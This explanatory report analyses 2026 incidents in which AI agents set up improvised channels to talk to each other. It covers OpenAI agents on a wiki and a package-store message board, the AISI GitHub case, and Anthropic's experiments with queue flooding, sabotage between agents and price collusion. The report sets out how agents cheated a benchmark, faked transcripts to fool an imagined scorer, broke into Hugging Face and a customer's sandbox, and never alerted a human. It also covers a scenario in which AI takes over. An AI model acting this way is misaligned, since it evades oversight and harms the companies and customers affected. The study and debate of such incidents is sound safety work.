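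The number of agents is less certain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 3,700 distinct names over six weeks, or about five posts per name. But the agents named themselves, so one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one, as Anthropic's agents did when naming their branches. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) refers to thousands of agents, which is a reasonable inference from the names rather than a count.

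At first, the researchers had only indirect evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Many posts carried names such as OpenAIResearchApr23, and noze reports that 98.5% of the DSEWiki edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone can choose such a name or rent a machine from Azure, so neither was proof. The timing was stronger evidence, because addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, a day before the posts stopped. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

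That confirmation does not cover every site people have since linked to the case. Reuters describes how investigators matched text, user names and obscure questions from DSEWiki with posts elsewhere. Those it interviewed agreed that agents had used more than 10 other sites, but their counts differed and Reuters could not verify each one.

### Why agents looked in the same places

DSEWiki was an unlikely place to meet. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered a similar problem, in which two strangers have to meet in a city but cannot discuss where. Each tries to think of a place the other would also find obvious, such as the main railway station. Schelling called such a place a focal point.

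noze applies this idea to the wiki, but the comparison needs an adjustment. Schelling's strangers succeed by thinking about each other. Copies of a model may arrive at the same place without doing so, simply because they tend to try similar things. An agent could be looking only for somewhere to save its own notes and still end up where its peers are.

Some evidence suggests that different models would look in similar places. When researchers were searching for agents on the web, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of software might accept edits through ordinary page requests, and its answers included early wikis. Willison reports that when asked to name some, Kimi listed UseModWiki, the ancestor of DSEWiki's software, second among the wikis. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that investigators also found boards by asking OpenAI's model Sol where it would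 look. Kimi does not share weights with OpenAI's models, so some of this agreement probably comes from similar training text.

This explains the kind of software better than the choice of site. The agents tried several sites, and one of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that they had used "a variety of venues" and many approaches. Posts on most sites may have found no readers. Once a few posts had accumulated on DSEWiki, however, an agent that tried several wikis was more likely to find other agents' posts there than elsewhere, and its own posts made the site easier for the next agent to notice. Through this process, known as stigmergy, a slight shared preference can lead to a fixed meeting place. Willison suggests another possibility, that the model had learned about this particular wiki in training, so later agents started out knowing where to go.

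It is easier to explain why agents met in the package store, because without internet access they could reach hardly any other services. The fewer services agents can reach, the more likely they are to meet in one of them, so isolation can have the side effect of bringing them together.

### The part played by training

OpenAI believes that training gave its agents the habit of looking for other agents. The company trains its models to work in teams with a collaboration tool, which lets an agent start a few subagents and exchange information with them. Contact with other agents is useful in these exercises, and OpenAI thinks the models generalised from this and began to look for other agents even when they did not have the tool.

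Reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the habit. In this stage of training, a model attempts a task many times, and the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. An agent that finds a missing answer in another agent's note may pass a task it would otherwise have failed. Because the training does not distinguish between solving the task and using the note, it can reinforce both.

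To investigate, OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training runs and found that, in rare cases, agents had communicated through improvised channels. Often, one agent had first written to a shared service to use it as memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents then came across what it had written and inferred that they could collaborate there.

OpenAI also measured the behaviour over a training run for the model responsible for most of the July activity. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI had not intended agents to share, became much more common. This is roughly what one would expect if reward were responsible, because a shared answer can help an agent pass a task in a way that a stray note can't.

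The cause could also be simpler. If the shared services filled up with answers over time, later agents would have had more to exchange even if training had not changed their inclinations. The July board is some evidence that this is not the whole explanation, because OpenAI had just closed the routes that agents used earlier, and agents whose training had overlapped with the first board soon set up another by a different method. OpenAI has not reported the most informative comparison, which would be to put versions of the model from before and after that training into the same empty environment and see how often each starts a channel. Wijk and colleagues heard the training explanation from a researcher but did not investigate it, because the model's training was outside their scope.

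The agents on the July board began their messages with "zz", which Mowshowitz traces to the ZZZ pages on the wiki. The researchers who found the wiki posts think the two groups of agents were separate. If so, training might have carried the convention from one group to the other. But using a name that sorts to the end of a list is a simple trick, and copies of similar models could easily have come up with it independently.

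Related behaviour began before May. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records of a service that opens web addresses and checks them for threats. From 6 March, agents used the service to reach data they could not get directly. Many of their later requests were for the same sources the wiki agents used, and these requests dropped off on the same day as the wiki posts. Simpler requests from November 2025 may have had the same origin.

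Cable and colleagues write that this progression is consistent with learning over several training runs but does not prove it. The requests were also attempts to get data, not to contact other agents. They support OpenAI's broader finding that its models increasingly use the services around them in unintended ways, but do little to explain why the models began to communicate.

OpenAI's collaboration tool cannot explain every case. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. According to the law firm Steptoe, most of the runs involved used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and AISI also calls the result a "message board".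 Anthropic may train its models to cooperate in similar ways, but the GitHub case could also have a more general cause, such as the many examples in all these models' training text of people asking strangers for help.

### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

Most of the agents in the July tests never joined the board. Task difficulty made a large difference to which ones did.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

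The contrast is even greater when calculated per task. If the agents discussed D different tasks, 0.93D of them came from the 198 that no model had solved and 0.07D from the other 700. The ratio between the two rates is

(0.93D / 198) ÷ (0.07D / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, but one with an impossible task has no natural stopping point. When it runs out of legitimate ideas, it tries less legitimate ones, including probing the services around it. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when they were allowed more reasoning. These two factors overlap because hard tasks also lead to long runs, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed. The 93% also reflects what happened after agents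 had joined, since those with unsolvable tasks had more reason to ask for help.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved, though an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. Under either figure, an operator that gives thousands of agents a set of tasks like this gives many of them a reason to look for another way to pass.

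Agents can improvise channels even when their task is possible. The wiki agents' questions had answers, but a minute was often too short to find one. In the AISI runs, mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that there was no solution within the rules. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed. Fixing broken tasks should make improvised channels less common, but these runs give reason to doubt it would eliminate them.

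### The chance that at least one agent finds a way

Even if very few agents would ever start a channel, a large group may contain one that does. Let p be the chance that a single agent finds a usable channel during its run, and let N be the number of agents. One agent fails to find a channel with probability 1 − p. If the agents are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

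1 − (1 − p)^N

The table gives this chance for two values of p, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

| Number of agents | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63.2% |

If p, the chance that any one agent finds a channel, is one in a thousand, an operator who tests 100 agents has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. With 10,000 agents, the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group, a channel is almost certain. Making each agent ten times less likely to find one only offsets a tenfold increase in their number. To keep the chance of a channel below 1% with 10,000 agents, p would have to be about one in a million.

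The AISI case is only one incident, so it is weak evidence about the size of p. If p had been 0.001, the chance of at least one agent starting a channel in 122 runs would have been about 11%. The incident may therefore have been bad luck, or p may have been much higher because the agents had open access to the internet.

The formula assumes that each agent's behavior is independent of the others', which is a poor description of copies of one model. Suppose a developer does not know whether a new model tends to look for channels, and p is equally likely to be 0.002 for every copy or zero for every copy. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of a channel among 10,000 agents is now only about 50%, because half the time no copy ever looks. In the other half of cases, about 20 agents find a way, instead of the 10 that the average would suggest. Shared weights can therefore make a channel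 less likely overall while making it more likely that several agents find one at once, and a channel requires several finders in one place.

Agents also stop being independent as soon as one of them leaves a note. Reading an existing message is easier than thinking of a new place to leave one, so p rises for every later agent. This is how one agent's request for help on 8 July could lead to a board with about 1,200 participants.

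The agents do not have to run at the same time. If a store keeps its files, an agent can find a note left weeks earlier during someone else's run. An operator who runs 100 agents a day on the same store reaches a total of 10,000 in 100 days, though no more than 100 ever run at once. Training adds to the effect if it rewards agents that find a channel, because p is then higher for the next version of the model before any of its copies has seen a note.

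## How 1,200 agents organised themselves in July 2026

One of OpenAI's agents started a message board on 8 July 2026, and by 13 July it had about 1,200 participants. OpenAI had meant them all to work alone, but they sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and made rules for it. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from OpenAI's technical report and from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at the company examining the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise it.

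### A test the agents could already pass

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag, and submit it as proof. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counts as failure. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its commercial products. It gave the agents different budgets, some large enough for several days of work.

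About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI says was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The program it had to attack discarded all output from the weakness, so no permitted attack could reveal the flag. The agent found that it could create folders in OpenAI's package store, and about seven hours later it used a folder's name to ask other agents for ideas.

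Within an hour of that request, another agent suggested that all the flags came from a formula that agents could work out for themselves. A third agent obtained a real flag and found that it matched the formula. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group had a universal cheat within four hours.

The agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents never found this out. They called an agent "poisoned" once a calculated flag had appeared in its transcript, because they expected the scorer to detect it.

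Over the following days, the group worked mostly on getting past this imaginary check. Some agents tried to substitute easier versions of the programs they had to attack. Others tried to interfere with the scoring or make their own records show a legitimate solution.

### What the agents wrote to each other

Wijk and colleagues used simple text rules to sort the messages, so the counts in this table are approximate.

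| Kind of message | Number, 7–13 July | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | An agent doesn't have the tool that another wants, but offers to review its code. |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | An agent asks whether another's research would help with its own task. |
| Results | 6,716 | An agent reports how an experiment went. |
| Files | 5,161 | An agent posts its notes or a script. |
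| Coordination | 3,810 | An agent claims a job or asks others to wait. |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | A script posts regular signals that an agent's container is still running. |

Nearly 25,000 messages were replies that named their sender or intended recipient, so the agents were conversing, not just posting announcements. Because a folder name holds little text, they wrote in a compressed style and split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Other agents often understood messages that seem too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same or similar models, with similar tasks, already shared much of the context.

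Some agents with identical tasks formed small teams. A few of these teams looked for legitimate solutions, though OpenAI had not permitted agents to collaborate on those either.

### A successor with a larger budget

When an agent's budget runs out, it stops, and its unfinished work normally stops too. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget introduced itself on the board and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over its research, and posted a compressed file of findings and current projects. The new agent read that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected a certain piece of source code, and skipped that step.

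The successor soon became the most active coordinator of the cheating research. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, it wrote that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busy with Hugging Face.

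Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had worked at least once on something that traced back to the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. Because a single assignment was enough for an agent to count, even 48% would not mean that one agent ran the board.

The successor also had much less power than an ordinary orchestrator. It had not started the other agents, could not stop them and saw only what they posted. In Anthropic's tests, naming one agent as chief executive in the prompt made little difference to how a swarm worked. OpenAI's successor had no title, but it had a head start in the research and the other agents wanted the same result, which probably helped it more than a title would have.

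### Mailboxes, holds and vetoes

The board soon became hard to read. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries took up 14 megabytes. One agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. It tried to leave a message in a neighbour's mailbox, found that the neighbour didn't have one, and posted the message in the usual place.

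Mailboxes then spread slowly. The neighbour wrote to the new mailbox about five hours later and set up its own. Later, another agent looked into a mailbox minutes after it was created and copied the idea. That agent's own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. Copies of one model can easily invent the same thing independently, but a mailbox is useless until other agents know to look for it.

The agents also had words for managing shared work. An agent used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and VETO to object to a proposal. An item could have an owner, the only agent supposed to change it. Nothing enforced these rules, so they worked only when agents chose to follow them.

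In one case, the agents handled a missing file well. A team had built an easier replacement for one of the test programs and saved it in the package store, with an agent that Wijk and colleagues call B as its owner. The saved copy disappeared, and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had its own copy but hesitated to upload it because only B was supposed to write to that location. While waiting, D tested its copy and looked up what a teammate had done in a similar situation. It then announced a countdown to give others time to object. Nobody did, and D uploaded the file. When B returned, it thanked D and promised not to overwrite the new copy.

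D's countdown gave its teammates a real chance to object, but another agent used much the same procedure without allowing enough time. It proposed a riskier step and wrote that it would go ahead in about 40 seconds unless somebody vetoed it. Agents see a new message only when they next check the board, so it's unlikely that many had read the proposal by then. The agent noted that there had been no veto and continued, which made its own decision look like the group's.

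Agents also ignored rules outright. One agent issued a HOLD on some shared code, then found that another agent had changed the code anyway, so the first agent's scheduled job would run the wrong version. The first agent suspected that the other was reckless or malicious.

### Signed messages after a case of mistaken identity

Any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, one agent reported that it had confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent and triggered something unintended. Within about half an hour, CDA23, an important coordinator that day, posted a key for signing messages.

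Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The agent keeps one key private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, and changing the message makes its existing signature invalid.

At least 19 agents published keys by the end of the day. Together they signed 429 messages, 90 of which came from CDA23. Some agents checked the signatures before acting, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it, so the signature would have given that agent no protection.

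Even a valid signature proves only that a message comes from whoever published the key. Nobody could confirm that the first key posted under a name belonged to the agent that had previously used it. The scheme let agents confirm which of them had given an order, but it did not involve permission from OpenAI, and none of the agents had the authority to order an attack on another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

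The attack grew out of the research into the scorer. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of other agents' attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent found and posted working access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset.

Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return internal data. A second agent repeated this and shared the method. About 20% of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined the attack. That afternoon, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time. They split into specialised "lanes", and new coordinators assigned agents to each.

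The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 is lower, probably because many of the others had stopped running before the attack or spent little time on the board.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, took credentials for several internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never became part of the product. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, according to SuperDataScience. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days.

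Agents also broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud host Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They stored files in a stranger's account at another company.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity then fell sharply. This case doesn't show whether the group could have carried on without its coordinators, because so many ordinary members stopped with them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

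### Why agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several reasons for joining. The investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
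| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or transcripts. Few could explain how Hugging Face's data would help them. The agent that first ran commands on the company's systems did so in case old logs contained something new, even if every earlier attempt had failed.

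Only 21 agents mentioned helping others, so loyalty to the group does not seem to have been the usual reason for joining. The agents could cooperate without it because they were not competing. Anything one agent learned about the scorer would be just as useful to the rest, and sharing it would not put that agent at a disadvantage.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason is a good justification, but both probably had some influence. An agent with an impossible task had no legitimate way to succeed, and it found hundreds of others on the board already breaking the rules. OpenAI also trains its models to collaborate, so the agents may have treated requests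 from other agents as instructions.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but kept using its stolen access. A third, which could send email from the hacked sandbox, considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent dropped it.

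Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* cites this veto as an example of agents asking each other what was allowed. The veto shows that the board could restrain its members, but it applied to one email while the attack continued, and the agents were seeking permission from a group that was itself carrying out a break-in.

Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some decided it wasn't their task, others saw no easy way to do it, and none looked for one.

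### Why some agents risked their own task

The group learned some things only because agents were willing to risk failing. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scoring works. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed that agents could leave behind a small script, a "tripwire", that would post a message to the board when the scoring began. An agent that did this would gain nothing, and a faulty script could spoil its result.

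Several agents near the end of their budgets tried using tripwires. Some set off their own by mistake and apologised for the false alarm. When agent 49903's turn came, it estimated that a tripwire carried more than a 10% risk of failure and had less than a 5% chance of helping its own result, so it deleted the script minutes before submitting.

The difference between 49903 and the volunteers has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose an agent believes it will pass with probability q, and an experiment would ruin a passing run with probability r. By its own estimate, the experiment costs it

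q × r

of a pass. If q is 0.9 and r is 0.2, the cost is 0.18. If the agent considers itself poisoned and puts q at 0.01, the cost is only 0.002. (These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from the transcripts.) Poisoned agents and those with little budget left were therefore the easiest to persuade, and recruiters looked for them.

The recruiters could be insistent. One told a poisoned agent that there was "NO scoring value loss" in the experiment and that the result would save hundreds. The agent had already promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours, but seems to have gone ahead. Another worried about throwing away its very large remaining budget, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". A third agreed to try something that might crash its container, announced the attempt and never posted again. The others then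 warned everyone not to repeat it.

All these calculations rested on a false belief. Poisoned agents knew the right flag and could have passed by submitting it, since nobody was checking transcripts. The true value of q was close to 1, so they gave up far more than they thought. Because most believed they had little to lose, their willingness to help is weaker evidence of altruism than it first appears.

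Agents built tools that were useful only for other agents' tasks, and many explained this in their chains of thought as helping "peers". Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades, in which one agent helped another on condition that it returned the favour. They also didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work while contributing nothing.

### What coordination added

The tripwires are the clearest example of something the group could do but a single agent could not. On 11 July, after many failed attempts, a dozen or more agents contributed ideas, files or corrections to one recruit's script. After the recruit submitted its answer, the script reported the beginning of the exact command that started the scoring, and later agents used this to design better tripwires. An agent could not have done this alone with any budget, because another agent had to be running to receive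 the message.

Other achievements are harder to credit to coordination. Agents built easier versions of many of the test programs and got them into the package store. They also found ways to make their transcripts show false results, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of this. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have managed as much. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by giving one agent the whole group's budget.

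In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found both the access tokens and the first way in. The group suggested the search, repeated the method and followed up on it. Different agents made the later breakthroughs, and hundreds of agents could use each one within hours. Coordination probably made the attack much faster and broader, but a single agent might still have got into Hugging Face.

The group never achieved its main goal of finding a general way past the check it believed existed. Agents placed their easier programs in the store, but OpenAI found no evidence that any task ran one. The successor hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test programs and sent agents to look. They found no connection, and the successor seemed to lose interest in the attack.

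The group had the formula for the flags within four hours. Hundreds of agents kept working for days, but this could not earn them a higher score than submitting a calculated flag, which would have earned full marks. Some agents may have submitted calculated flags in the end; Wijk and colleagues did not investigate what each one submitted.

This mistake was hard for the agents to correct. An agent could submit a calculated flag to see whether it passed, but it then stopped running before it could report the result. The agents set up the tripwires partly to find out whether such flags passed. Meanwhile, every new agent could read on the board that the scorer was strict.

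### Takeover warning or engineering failure

After the report came out, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that in her personal view the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a group that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's permission. Such a group could recruit newer models and interfere with the systems meant to find it. As the company handed more work to AI, the group could gradually gain control of the company. Platformer reports that her account added to a debate about whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to control the pace of frontier AI development.

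The July incident supports part of this argument, though "halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement. Agents kept projects going after individual members had stopped, recruited newcomers quickly and gathered access that might be useful later. But they did this to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people, as Cotra acknowledges. Her forecast depends on whether more capable agents would also want to keep control of a company's systems, or would keep it as a step towards some other goal. The incident provides little evidence about that.

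Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for calling the incident an AI civilisation and a conspiracy. In Olson's view, such language makes the systems sound human and draws attention away from OpenAI's failures. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She also says that talk of autonomy helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its models look powerful.

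The critics have a strong case that OpenAI could have prevented the incident. It gave agents impossible tasks and a shared store where they could leave text, and it resumed the tests one day after replacing a store that agents had already compromised. But a preventable incident can still reveal something about the agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes a similar point, that a company can be responsible for models it doesn't fully control. The evidence for the delegation and the vetoes is what agents posted and then did, so it doesn't depend on whether a model can want anything.

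OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments after the incident, agents using the system prompt and harness from its commercial products were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test, which suggests that customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way. However, the communication was less unusual than the attack, since agents had already improvised message boards in May and AISI saw something similar with another company's model.

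## Agents that share resources but not goals

Agents that work for different users often compete, unlike the agents on the July message board. They may need the same computing time, have conflicting instructions, or sell to the same customers. Anthropic tested all three situations in 2026. The agents interfered with each other when they needed the same computing time or had conflicting instructions, but as sellers they cooperated at their customers' expense.

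### A queue that hardly anyone gets through

In the job-queue experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

When agents compete for a shared resource, each has an incentive to request it frequently. Suppose ten agents are waiting, one slot opens each minute, and the system picks a request at random to fill it. If every agent sends one request a minute, each has a 10% chance. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second sends 1,800 a minute, while the other nine send nine in total, so it gets the slot over 99% of the time. If the others do the same, each agent's chance returns to 10%, but the system now has to handle 18,000 requests a minute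 instead of ten. If refusing requests uses bandwidth that jobs also need, fewer jobs get through than before. An agent that slows down alone only reduces its own chance of getting a slot.

Anthropic gives no figure for how many jobs the system could have run if the agents had taken turns, so the run shows how much effort they wasted but not how many more jobs they could have completed.

Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service. Each agent makes calls whenever they help its own task, so the allowance runs out long before it resets. Every agent then stalls, including those that made few calls. They also cite a simulation called GovSim, in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. The models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

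Asking each organisation to restrain its own agents does not prevent overuse of shared resources, because less restrained agents take whatever the others leave. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever runs the shared system impose quotas, rationing or prices, with automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high.

A quota stops the flood but can leave capacity idle when some agents have no work. It also has to apply to the customer, since a customer with a limit per agent can simply start more agents. A price lets agents with urgent work ask more often. Let V be the value of a slot to each of n agents and c the charge per request, and suppose an agent's chance of getting the slot equals its share of all requests. In the standard economic model of such contests, each agent then sends this many requests per slot:

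(n − 1)V / (n²c)

With ten agents, a slot worth $1 and a charge of a tenth of a cent per request, each agent sends 90 requests. At one cent, each sends nine. As the charge approaches zero, the number grows without limit. The formula assumes that agents treat spending their users' money as a cost, which a developer would have to check. For a simple job queue, it may be easier to give each agent a numbered place in line, so that repeating a request gains it nothing.

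Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on good practice, but adds that this depends on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate. In another of its tests, agents could talk to each other while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the group does best if everyone cooperates but each player can gain by betraying the others. The agents all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

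### One program, three languages

Anthropic based its test of conflicting instructions on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three instances of the same model each had their own virtual machine, and a program written in Python ran on a fourth. Anthropic told each agent to move the program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

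An agent in this position finds that its work keeps disappearing. All the models quickly assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the other agents while protecting their own work. They stopped each other's programs, blocked each other's access and sometimes disguised their own software.

Anthropic classified an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed to end the conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most were settled by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled the conflict within two hours.

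Anthropic did not find that models become steadily more cooperative as they become more capable, although these results could suggest it. Mythos agents often locked the others out before they resolved the conflict productively. In some episodes, one agent won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces in its final tally.

A more capable model is better at working out that rival agents are following their own instructions, but it can also shut them out faster. Anthropic suggests that cooperation depends on whether an agent considers what the others are trying to do, and whether it has the judgement to stop and ask a person when its instructions are ambiguous. An agent can be excellent at programming and still fail to consider other agents' aims or ask for clarification.

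The truces also varied in quality. In many, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

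This ended the fighting, but the agents had settled a question that the people who gave the instructions should have decided. Only those people could know whether speed was the right test, or whether one of them had a good reason to insist on Go. A truce rate of 98% is encouraging, but it does not show how often users got a say. It would be safer to decide in advance who may change the program, so that a second agent has to ask before it starts.

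### Sellers that stop competing

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and set their own selling prices. Each was supposed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If the goods are identical, a seller that charges slightly less than the rest takes all the customers, so competition should push prices down almost to cost.

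With a private channel, the agents began to collude in the first round. One pointed out that they all paid the same wholesale price and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. A private channel that could help agents share a job queue can also help them overcharge customers.

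Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. *Position* (2026), a conference paper in favour of certifying AI agents that make market decisions, explains that competition law largely tolerates this. One reason is that it is hard for people to do. If it is easy for AI agents, customers could pay cartel prices even though the sellers never agreed to fix them.

### When keeping prices high pays

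Suppose n equal sellers together earn a profit of Π per round when they all charge the monopoly price, so each earns Π/n. A seller that slightly undercuts the others can take almost all of Π for one round. The others then retaliate by cutting their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit from then on.

A seller's choice depends on its discount factor δ, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round. If δ is 0.9, next round's dollar is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the price high forever is worth

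Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π / (n(1 − δ))

Undercutting is worth Π. High prices can therefore last if Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To deter undercutting, δ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. Suppose the total profit is $120 per round and δ is 0.8. Each of three sellers earns $40 a round, worth $200 in the long run, which is more than the $120 it could earn once by undercutting the others. Each of eight sellers earns $15 a round, worth only $75 in the long run, so it would gain by undercutting.

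In this model, collusion gets harder with more sellers but much easier with frequent price changes. A seller that values next year's profit 5% less than this year's and sets a new price every day has a δ of about 0.9999, so the condition holds even for thousands of sellers. However, the formula applies only if the sellers have already found a common price and will all punish anyone who undercuts it, which may be the hardest part of colluding without an agreement.

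Experimental results are consistent with this. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had two to five copies of a DeepSeek reasoning model play a pricing game without exchanging messages. They told the agents to use a δ of 0.95, which would satisfy the condition for up to 20 sellers, although the condition is only a rough guide here because the goods were not perfect substitutes. They ran each setting ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

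| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | +22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | +46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | +23% |
| 5 | never settled | $1.51 (lowest price at the end) | $1.31 | +15% |

The published differences for the larger groups are smaller than the table's, at 36%, 11% and 3%, because Keppo and colleagues compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table uses the value that the game's demand formula gives for each group. Three sellers reached the monopoly price of about $2.00. Five never agreed on a price but still charged clearly more than the competitive price, so adding sellers weakened collusion less than it appears from the published figures.

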